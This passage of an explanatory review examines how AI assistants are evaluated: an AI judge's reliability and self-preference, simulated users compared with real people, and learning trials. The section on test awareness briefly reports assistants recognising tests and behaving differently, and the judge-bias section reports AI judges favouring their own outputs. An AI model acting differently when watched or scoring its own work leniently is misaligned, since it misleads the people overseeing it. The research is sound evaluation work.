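Results for single metrics are much less certain, because each assistant has only six conversations per metric. In one of the more striking findings, assistants were 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try for themselves than they were with adults, a difference of eight conversations out of 30. With hundreds of metrics to compare, some gaps of this size would probably arise by chance.

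The ranking also depends on how much weight each source benchmark gets. Two of the 26 benchmarks supply more than half of the metrics for harmful behaviour. When the team gave every benchmark equal weight, GPT-5.6 Luna's score for avoiding harm fell from 66.3% to 58.5%, and the model dropped from second place to fourth.

### Checks on the judge

The judge received the transcript, the definition of the metric and, where needed, a note by Claude Sonnet 5 on how to handle conflicting evidence. The team withheld the scenario, the simulated user's instructions, any example conversations and whether the behaviour counted for or against the assistant. This should keep the judge from marking an assistant down because the scenario was designed to make it fail, although many definitions presumably make it obvious which behaviours are bad.

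To test repeatability, the team had the judge assess the same 240 conversations three times. All three verdicts agreed for 82.5% of them, and the kappa was 0.731. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge was more consistent about harmful behaviours (0.815) than about desirable ones (0.653), for which its three verdicts were not all the same in a quarter of the conversations. These random errors largely average out over thousands of conversations, but a consistent bias does not. A judge that always favoured one assistant could still have a perfect kappa.

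Human ratings are a better test of whether the verdicts are right. Ten experts from the project checked 87 of the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 70, disagreed with six and were unsure about 11. They could see the judge's verdicts and explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree.

A separate panel of 19 outside experts rated 162 conversations, only 36 of which had more than one reviewer. The judge matched the panel's majority rating in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667, but it is unclear how many conversations this covers. If the figure comes from those 36, its margin of error is at least 12 points either way. Those 36 also came from an earlier set of assistants and covered only four metrics.

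The expert reviewers often disagreed. Pairs of reviewers gave the same rating only 44.4% of the time, with three ratings to choose from, when judging whether an assistant had helped a learner build up an answer step by step. This metric belongs to learning, the area where the assistants scored lowest. Some reviewers distinguished between supporting a learner's reasoning and simply giving step-by-step instructions, so a low score on this metric may partly reflect an unclear definition.

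The panel also assessed whether the example conversations properly tested their metrics. In 33 assessments covering 18 metrics, it found the examples adequate 20 times, was unsure ten times and found them inadequate three times. This shows a weakness, though the sample is too small to estimate how many of the 809 metrics it affects.

In one source benchmark, about assistants that intrude on a user's planning, all ten assistants failed every harmful-behaviour metric in all 420 conversations. The assistants may all share this failing, but a definition that almost any reply would meet could produce the same result. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the definitions and verdicts before blaming the assistants. Excluding those conversations would raise the overall score for avoiding harm only slightly, from 53.1% to about 54.2%.

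None of these checks shows whether the judge more often reports a behaviour that isn't there or misses one that is. This matters because either error moves the scores for showing desirable behaviours and avoiding harmful ones in opposite directions. Suppose the judge never misses a behaviour but wrongly reports one in a tenth of the conversations where it is absent. The assistants would then look both more helpful and more harmful than they are. Their true scores would be about 65% for showing desirable behaviours and 59% for avoiding harmful ones, a gap of about six points instead of the reported 15.6.

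No published result shows that the judge leans this way, but such a lean could explain much of why assistants scored better at helping than at avoiding harm. The team also cautions that the two sets of metrics test different behaviours, so the gap doesn't show that avoiding harm is inherently harder.

### The judge's own score

GPT-5.6 Luna judged its own conversations and came second on both measures, just behind GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family. Their high rankings could simply mean that both are good assistants. The overlap between the judge and the models it scored is a flaw in the design, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report no comparison with another judge that would show whether it changed the scores.

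Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight models as judges, including five of the ten that ImpactBench scored, though not Luna. The models answered 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question, including its own. The researchers measured self-preference by comparing ranks for the same answer:

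rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the rank bias is 2. Both rankings are of the same answer, so writing good answers does not by itself raise a model's measured self-preference.

All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The two OpenAI models had the largest biases, 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Hiding the models' names does not prevent the bias, since the names were hidden throughout the main test, and revealing them slightly reduced it. In 200 simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the average bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

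The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, but here Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. A strict judge can produce both results by giving its own answers low scores and everyone else's even lower ones. In ImpactBench, strictness would lower all ten assistants' scores without changing their order much, whereas self-preference could change it.

Ansari and colleagues had no independent standard for which answers were best because their physician review was unfinished. Their judges also compared answers side by side, while ImpactBench's judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on one conversation at a time.

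Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that AI judges show less self-preference in yes-or-no judging than in side-by-side comparison. In one of their tests, a program could check objectively whether a piece of code worked. When code had failed such a check, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass it wrongly if GPT-5 had written it as it was if an unrelated model had. But in a test of following simple instructions, only two of the 12 judges clearly favoured themselves.

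They also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that is one of ImpactBench's 26 sources. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of five models from different families, and adjusted for the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 overscored itself by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B by almost 11. Two Llama models showed no consistent self-preference. The bias was worse on criteria describing bad behaviour, which are the criteria on which ImpactBench's assistants differ most.

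Subtracting a bonus the size of GPT-5's, 4.6 points, from Luna's 74.9% for desirable behaviours would move Luna from second place to fifth. A bonus of that size would explain less than a third of Luna's lead of almost 16 points over DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Evidence about judges favouring related models is mixed. On HealthBench, GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, both from OpenAI, each scored the other slightly too low. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge preferred smaller models from its own family 3.8 points more often than other judges did, and a Llama judge 2.6 points more often, but a Qwen judge did so 2.8 points less often. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that assess images as well as text, did find a preference among Qwen models, in nine of 12 pairings of related models. *Who Judges Matters*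 (2026) cites research from 2025 in which judges favoured models that behave like them, so choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid this bias.

Self-preference in Luna is therefore likely enough to need testing, but its size can't be inferred from results for another model. The test would be fairly simple because the transcripts already exist. Several judges from outside the ten could reassess the transcripts, and any drop in Luna's and Terra's scores relative to the rest would show how much the original judge had favoured those two models. Pombal and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict of several judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it.

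Claude Opus 5 may have drafted metrics that reward the way Claude models tend to behave, although researchers reviewed the drafts. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Google.org also supported the project financially, and the project scored two Google models. They came sixth and eighth for desirable behaviours, so the results show no sign of favouritism.

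### A simulated user looking for failures

The simulated user's instructions named the metric, gave the opening part of its definition and described what would count as a failure. The simulated user was also instructed to persist and to change tactics if the assistant deflected a request. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, the project's technical documentation from MIT Media Lab, describes the user model as adversarially prompted to probe for failures.

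The information goes to the examiner and the assistant never sees it, so this is not data leakage. Its most likely effect is to lower the scores. Ten experts rated the pressure on the assistant in 86 conversations and called it significant or extreme in 61 of them. A real user might accept the first reply and never provoke the failure. The overall results therefore don't mean that assistants behave harmfully in 47% of ordinary conversations, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading them that way.

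The contribution of the instructions to seek failures is less clear. In a trial with 12 metrics and three assistants, the judge found failures in 39.8% of conversations with those instructions and 35.9% without them. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to 12.0 points, so the effect could be zero or fairly large. The planned moves had a clearer benefit. With them, repeated runs of a conversation differed 6.1% of the time in which parts of the scenario they covered, compared with 18.9% without them. This makes the comparison between assistants fairer, though it may not make the simulated users more like real ones.

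The pressure may still be uneven because Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes talked to another copy of itself, and it might challenge its own replies more or less readily than those of other models. No published result shows a difference either way. Ansari and colleagues avoided the problem by having a model from an unrelated family, Mistral Small 3.1, play every patient. ImpactBench uses Claude Sonnet 5 for its simulated users because five experts rated it the most realistic of six candidates without knowing which model was which.

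### Public test items and assistants that notice a test

Several of the source benchmarks were public before the ten assistants were tested, so their questions and scoring criteria may have leaked into some assistants' training data. An assistant couldn't pass ImpactBench by repeating a memorised answer, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new scenarios and the simulated user reacts to each reply. But it could still have learned which behaviours the benchmarks reward.

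The risk of leakage will be greater for future models, because MIT Media Lab publishes ImpactBench's metrics, scenarios, transcripts and verdicts. Outsiders can use these to check the results, but developers can also use them to train for the test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues encourage developers to use failures on criteria such as autonomy and dependence when training their models. This will have worked if an assistant stops encouraging dependence in all conversations, but if it stops only in those that resemble the published ones, its score will rise without any benefit to users. The team could tell which has happened by comparing scores on the public scenarios with scores on a private set. There is no evidence that such leakage has affected the ImpactBench results so far.

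An assistant might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite earlier research on this, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by Needham and colleagues. A user who keeps making the same questionable request could well reveal the test. The team told the simulated user to act in ways that would make detection less likely, added typing errors to its messages, and scanned the transcripts for leaked instructions. They could not determine how often the assistants still noticed.

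Recognising a test could raise or lower an assistant's score. The assistant may be more careful than usual, which would inflate its score. The team cites research suggesting that some models misbehave in tests because misbehaviour seems to be expected of them, and says that some of the failures it recorded could be of this kind. One way to look for an effect would be to compare how the same assistant behaves in test conversations and in real ones where users ask for similar things.

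### From behaviour to outcomes

Fixing all of these problems would make ImpactBench a better measure of how assistants behave, but its metrics would still be what Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves". For example, an assistant can pass a metric for supporting a user's agency without making any user more independent.

The link between behaviour and outcome is stronger for some metrics than for others. If an assistant writes a student's whole essay, the student will probably learn less. It is harder to say whether a pet name does any harm. The outside experts questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always bad, and whether "real-world" social connection should include talking to friends online. With a yes-or-no verdict, a single compliment also scores the same as sustained flattery if both meet the definition.

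Many of the outcomes also take longer than six turns to develop. Dependence on an assistant or the loss of a skill may take months, and a reply that is harmless once could do harm if repeated daily. The team tested the models through the interfaces that developers use, without the memory, safeguards or learning modes that some products add. A student using a learning mode might get guidance on writing the essay, while the tested version wrote it for them.

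## Simulated users compared with real people

Many benchmarks of AI assistants, including ImpactBench, use a language model to play the user. If simulated users behave differently from real ones, the scores may not show how an assistant would do with people. Researchers can check for such differences by giving people and simulators the same tasks with the same assistant. Most of these comparisons cover customer service, tutoring, writing and medical advice, where success is easier to define than a change in loneliness or dependence.

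### Customer service

Two teams used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. The customer gets written instructions, such as to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. A program then checks whether the company's database is in the correct state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks, with three people per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

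The simulated customers were easier for the agent to serve than real ones. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. A real customer might say only that they need help with a return, so the agent has to ask for the details. Simulators often gave a name, an email address and an order number at once, and they were less likely to complain when something went wrong.

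Simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's length. The automatic check is also imperfect, because participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed it successful. Some participants may have missed an error in their order, but the check can also reject a reasonable solution.

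*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes research in which assistants scored much lower with simulators trained on real users' messages. The lower scores are consistent with ordinary simulators being too easy, but they don't prove that the trained simulators are realistic. Zhou's team tested one such simulator, UserLM-8B, and the agent did worse with it than with people. The team attributes the agent's low success to UserLM-8B's trouble following complex instructions. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it scored only 62 out of 100 for similarity to people, compared with 76 for the best general-purpose model and 93 for people compared with each other.

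### Differences between groups of users

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the other τ-bench study, used GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the customer changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Data leakage could explain some of this difference. Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the benchmark and may have seen its tasks in training, and a simulated customer that knows the solution could steer the agent towards it. The researchers could not separate this from the effect of a more capable model.

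They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks. The team sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, and measured the mismatch between people and simulation:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with people − success with simulated users|

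The sum runs over the difficulty levels, and wᵢ is the share of people's conversations at level i. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

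The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was significant when all ages were included. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the second group had only 22 people. Everyone in the first group was white and everyone in the second was Black, so the gap can't be attributed to dialect alone.

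The calibration errors are probably too high for every group, because the team used the same five runs both to sort the tasks and to score the simulation. If the agent completes a task 30% of the time in simulation, it has about a 17% chance of failing all five runs (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The task would then be recorded as having 0% simulated success, and a 30% success rate with people would look like an error in the simulation. American participants succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks in the 0% level. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks, but part of that gap might disappear if they reran the simulation. The sorting was the same for every group, so it is less likely to explain why the fit was worse for some.

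Changing the simulator's instructions gave mixed results. Telling it to be less polite improved the fit for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians and Kenyans, but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving it an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

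*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report (Smith, 2026), found that simulated survey respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which even "digital twins", which are modelled on particular people, failed to reproduce those people's views.

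### Tutoring and writing

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results for simulated users. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on maths problems or wrote documents with one of nine assistants, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o replayed the conversations as the user, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

A plain simulator's ratings had a rank correlation with people's of 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of each user, covering traits such as message length and how they respond to feedback, raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. But these figures compare averages for 27 groups, each made up of one assistant at one difficulty level or with one type of document. The same simulators gave different results at other levels:

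| What the correlation compares | Maths | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups of conversations | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The correlations for single conversations are low partly because people disagree. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time. The 0.37 for writing is low because people rated most of the assistants similarly. Their average ratings for seven of the nine were within 0.4 points of each other. The simulator could identify the two clearly worse assistants, but it did not rank the others reliably.

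The profiles may also have leaked information. Dou's team extracted each one from the conversation whose rating the simulator was supposed to match. Some profiles recorded how the person expressed emotion and confidence, which can depend on how well the assistant did. If a bad tutor frustrated someone, the profile could make the simulated student frustrated too, and the tutor's rating would fall for the same reason. A developer testing a new assistant would have no earlier conversation with it from which to extract a profile.

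Dou and colleagues also chose the best type of profile for each task using the same correlations they reported. In maths, correlations for the eight versions ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. In writing, a simulator with no profile, told only how long its messages should be, scored 0.71. The team then compared 18 assistants using the same set of simulated users for each, which prevents a profile from reflecting the assistant under test.

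### Relying on an AI's answer

Reliance is closer to what a benchmark of AI's effects on people would measure. In an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI agent's answer and decided whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried to reproduce its results with language models in place of the people. The table shows how often people and the closest-matching model, Mistral Small, relied on the agent, averaged over five subjects:

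| Agent's wording | People | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 86.7% | 42.9% |
| Moderately confident | 54.3% | 33.2% |
| Unsure | 9.4% | 11.1% |

Real people and the model simulating them both relied more on confident answers, but the effect was larger in people. Changing the wording from unsure to certain raised people's reliance by 77 points and the model's by 32.

Smaller effects were harder to reproduce. For example, people relied on the agent slightly more in mathematics than in law. Mistral Small's estimates of such differences between subject areas were off by 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.6 points for assuming no differences. Wang and Hu estimate that a second study of the same size with real people would differ from the first by about 3.5 points.

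The original researchers had not released individual choices or recorded which wording went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and a leading model might do better.

### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 1,298 people in the UK were given fictional medical cases. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively, and a fourth used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

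The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models, and ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient. These are the averages for the models alone and for simulated patients, with upper limits for the groups of people who used a model:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
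| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right action no more often than the fourth group, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. The models' medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. They mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message lacked important information.

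The simulated patients overestimated success and also poorly predicted which cases people would find difficult. Bean's team fitted a line predicting people's accuracy on each case from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference in simulation matched a ten-point difference among people. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were 0.20 to 0.33, depending on the model. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so simulation had no predictive value. With only ten cases per model, the slopes are imprecise, but the upper end of every margin of error was below 0.65.

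Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten simulated patients chose a right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Running ten simulations of a case therefore gave little more information than running one.

The trial took place in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether improvements on medical benchmarks will carry over to real users.

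### Predicting experiments the model has read about

A language model can appear to simulate people well because its training data described how they behaved. Suppose researchers ask a model to play participants in a famous psychology experiment, and its answers match the published result. The model may have been trained on the paper and be repeating its finding. This is a form of temporal leakage, because a model forecasting a new experiment would not have access to that experiment's results.

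Withholding the results from the prompt doesn't help if they are in the training data. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* therefore says that a fair simulation should use no earlier data from the experiment it simulates, but acknowledges that this is hard to enforce when another organisation trained the model on vast amounts of text. Changing the wording of the experiment may not be enough either, since a model could still recognise the design.

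A stronger test uses experiments whose results were not public when training ended. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *AI Forecasting*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects, and had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved, and accuracy remained high for unpublished studies. Simple recall therefore can't explain the whole result. GPT-4 may have drawn on similar earlier experiments, but that would be legitimate, because a forecaster could do the same.

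According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, *Nature* has since published the work with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author. In that version, the correlation was still high for studies not yet public at the end of training, but the predictions were systematically too large. Both can be true because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large experiments with 606 effects, though about as high as those of experts' combined forecasts.

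Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models to predict people's answers using 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of this training, it brought their best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers. Leaving out whole studies prevents the model from learning a study's results from some of its participants. But the underlying model may already have been trained on material about the same studies, since the data were openly available.

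The safest design is to record the predictions before anyone collects the data. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, from August 2026, reports a study that recorded them months in advance and found that GPT-4 could predict overall patterns in the answers. Predicting group patterns is easier than predicting what one person will do, and answering a questionnaire differs from having a long conversation in which each reply affects the next.

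### When simulation is worth using

Simulated users are much cheaper than real people. In SimulatorArena, a simulated conversation cost about 10 cents and a human one $5.33 or $6.50. At the lower human rate, ImpactBench's 48,540 conversations would have cost over $250,000. Simulation also lets developers run the same scenarios on every new version of an assistant, which is difficult with people because the participants change. It also avoids harming participants if an assistant gives dangerous advice.

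Simulated users are most useful when developers are looking for faults or comparing many versions of an assistant. If an assistant encourages a simulated user to stop taking medication, the developers have found something to fix, even if the simulated user is unrealistic. Estimating how often real users would receive such advice requires more realistic simulation. No standard correction exists either, because simulated users made assistants look too successful in customer service and medical advice but relied on confident answers less than real people do.

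*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes experiments that trained assistants with simulated users and then tested them with people. Some of the improvement did not carry over to people, and tests with simulators not used in training showed the same gap. Before recruiting participants, a developer could therefore use other simulators to detect whether an assistant had adapted to one simulator's behavior. These tests would miss faults that all simulators share, such as excessive politeness.

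Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Researchers can also combine the two kinds of data in one estimate, as van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, propose. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

estimate = average of many simulated answers + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

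The second average comes from people whose answers the researchers have both collected and simulated. If the simulator's answers are all ten points too high, this average is −10 and cancels the error. The simulations then affect the estimate's precision but don't bias it.

The gain in precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual answers. With unlimited simulations and the best weighting, a correlation of r makes n people as informative as n / (1 − r²). In SimulatorArena, the ordinary correlation for single conversations was about 0.4, so 100 people would be as informative as about 119. That gain is worthwhile at 10 cents a conversation, but it would not replace many participants.

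Simulated users are hardest to check against real people in the situations where they are most needed. Researchers can't ethically assign people in a suicidal crisis to an assistant that might make things worse, so they have no trial results to compare with the simulated ones. Bean and colleagues kept their participants safe by using fictional cases, and acknowledge that this left out the stress of real symptoms. To check simulations of a crisis, researchers could compare the simulated messages with those in real conversations that users have agreed to share. This would show whether the simulated users write like people in distress, but not how the assistant's replies would affect real people in that state.

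## Trials with people: performance with the assistant and without it

A trial with real people avoids the problems of simulated users, but how to interpret its results depends on whether participants still have the assistant when researchers measure the outcome. If they do, the score measures the joint performance of the person and the assistant.

Suppose pupils who never use AI score 50 on a maths test. Another group has relied on AI for a month, and their own ability has slipped to 45, but the assistant adds 20 points when they use it during the test. The difference between the groups is then:

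measured difference = (own ability after AI use − own ability of comparison group) + help during the test = (45 − 50) + 20 = 15

The AI group scores 65 with the assistant and appears to have gained 15 points, although its members' unaided performance has fallen by five. Testing everyone without the assistant removes the assistant's contribution to the score and reveals the loss.

Testing people with the assistant is appropriate when the question is how well they perform with it. Bean and colleagues, for example, tested people with a chatbot because they wanted to know how well people handle medical cases with its help. But such a score is not evidence that people learned something. Treating it as evidence of learning resembles data leakage, although no predictive model is involved, because the assistant supplies answers that people won't have when they work without it.

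### Practice and exams in Turkish schools

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured performance with an AI assistant and without it. Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey practised maths in three groups (Knowledge at Wharton). One group used GPT Base, a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The comparison group had only textbooks and other traditional resources. All three groups then took an exam on the same topic without AI.

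KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the comparison group:

| Group | Practice problems, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more correct | 17% lower score |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more correct | About the same score |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If the comparison group had solved 40 of 100 practice problems, the GPT Base group would have solved about 59 and the GPT Tutor group about 91. If the comparison group had then scored 40 in the exam, the GPT Base group would have scored about 33.

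The exam showed that one tool had done harm and the other had made no measurable difference, but a study that ended with the practice sessions would have judged both very effective. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, pupils with GPT Base copied its answers without fully understanding them, even when the answers were wrong. They also misjudged how much they had learned, so a questionnaire about learning would have been a poor substitute for the exam.

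*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller trial. Researchers gave 75 students on a course about mathematical proofs early access to an AI support system, while 78 others had to wait. While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher after adjustment for earlier homework. On a midterm without AI, its adjusted score was 2.47 points lower. The 95% interval for the midterm difference ran from −5.60 to 0.66, so the system may have done no harm, but there was little sign that the better homework reflected better understanding.

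AI doesn't always have this effect. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam and paid them for good results. Those who studied with an AI tutor took the exam without it and scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those who had only the textbook. The researchers had expected students to learn more if they had to read by themselves before using the tutor, but unrestricted access worked better.

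*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit. Many instructors in the trial built tools that hold back answers, such as a practice tutor that lets students lead and a programming assistant that explains errors but won't write graded code. Holding back answers is a plausible safeguard, but it can't be the whole explanation. GPT Tutor also held back answers, yet its pupils gained nothing in the exam, and Fischer and colleagues found that students learned more from the less restricted tutor.

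### Brain activity while writing with ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the most widely discussed study of AI and the brain, mostly measured people while they were using the tool. It recorded EEG from 54 people as they wrote essays in three sessions. A third used a language model, a third a search engine and a third no tools. Afterwards, participants answered questions about their essays, including whether they could quote from them and how far they felt the work was their own.

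The language-model group had the weakest connectivity overall, meaning that activity at different electrodes was less closely linked. This group was also doing a different task, since someone who asks ChatGPT for a paragraph and edits it composes fewer sentences than someone who starts with a blank page, and will probably type less. The EEG from these sessions can show how brain activity differs between the two ways of working, but not whether using ChatGPT changes brain activity afterwards.

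The interviews took place after the writing, but they have a related weakness. The language-model group was worst at quoting from their essays and felt the least ownership of them, but people find it harder to quote sentences they didn't write. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add in *Comment on* that a low sense of ownership may be an accurate report of who wrote the essay.

Only the fourth session tested people after they had stopped using the tool. Eighteen of the 54 participants returned and switched conditions, so those who had used a language model wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used a language model. If the two groups were equal, each had nine people. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the former language-model users' connectivity did not fully recover, and called the lasting deficit "cognitive debt".

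The study didn't include a comparison needed to support that conclusion. Participants in the fourth session were returning to essay prompts they had already seen, and Stanković and colleagues point out that familiarity alone could change both their EEG and their writing. A group that wrote about a familiar prompt with its usual tool would have shown how large this effect was. The former language-model users also always did the unaided session last, which is the same problem as a fixed order of blocks in other EEG studies. Two-thirds of the original participants did not take part in the fourth session, so those who did may not have been typical.

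The number of comparisons is another problem. Stanković and colleagues say Kosmyna's team appears to have run a separate analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ between groups or sessions, for each pair of electrodes, up to a limit of 1,000. Even with no real differences, 1,000 tests at the 5% level would produce about 50 significant results on average. Kosmyna's team used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings, but the critics could not tell what limit it set or whether it covered all the tests. Some figures for particular essay topics rested on only two to four essays per group.

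The critics calculate that the study would have needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. By the same formula, it would have needed about 100 for the more usual, less demanding 80% chance. That is still nearly twice as many people as took part in the first three sessions and more than five times as many as took part in the fourth.

They also found inconsistencies in the paper. Its results section says the former language-model users scored better at quoting in the fourth session, but its discussion says the other group did. In one EEG frequency band, the language-model group had more significant connections than the group without tools, contrary to the paper's overall conclusion.

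Stanković and colleagues go too far in one objection. They note that people who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as people who used no tool, and they take this as evidence against the idea that delegating more work to a tool creates more cognitive debt. With 18 people in each group, finding no difference doesn't show that there was none. Their broader criticism is still sound, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that other scientists also warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. Kosmyna's team also proposed a longer study and acknowledged that dividing the essay task into stages would make the EEG easier to interpret.

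### Four weeks with a chatbot

A trial can measure loneliness at the start and the end, although loneliness has no equivalent of an exam taken without AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, describes a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

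The four-week trial randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have open-ended conversations, personal ones or conversations on set topics that were not personal. Differences between these groups can therefore count as effects of the voice or the type of conversation. But everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots make people more or less lonely. Loneliness might have changed over those four weeks anyway.

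The analysis adjusted each person's final score for their starting score. This matters because people differ so much in their usual state, as the mood-tracking studies found. If one group happened to start with lonelier people, comparing only the final scores would make its version of the chatbot look harmful.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is the easiest result to misread, because the researchers did not assign how long each person used the chatbot. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot, and adjusting for loneliness at the start only partly deals with this. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also chat for longer, and their answers at the start would not show either change. To find out what longer use does, researchers would have to randomise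 something that changes it, such as a daily time limit.

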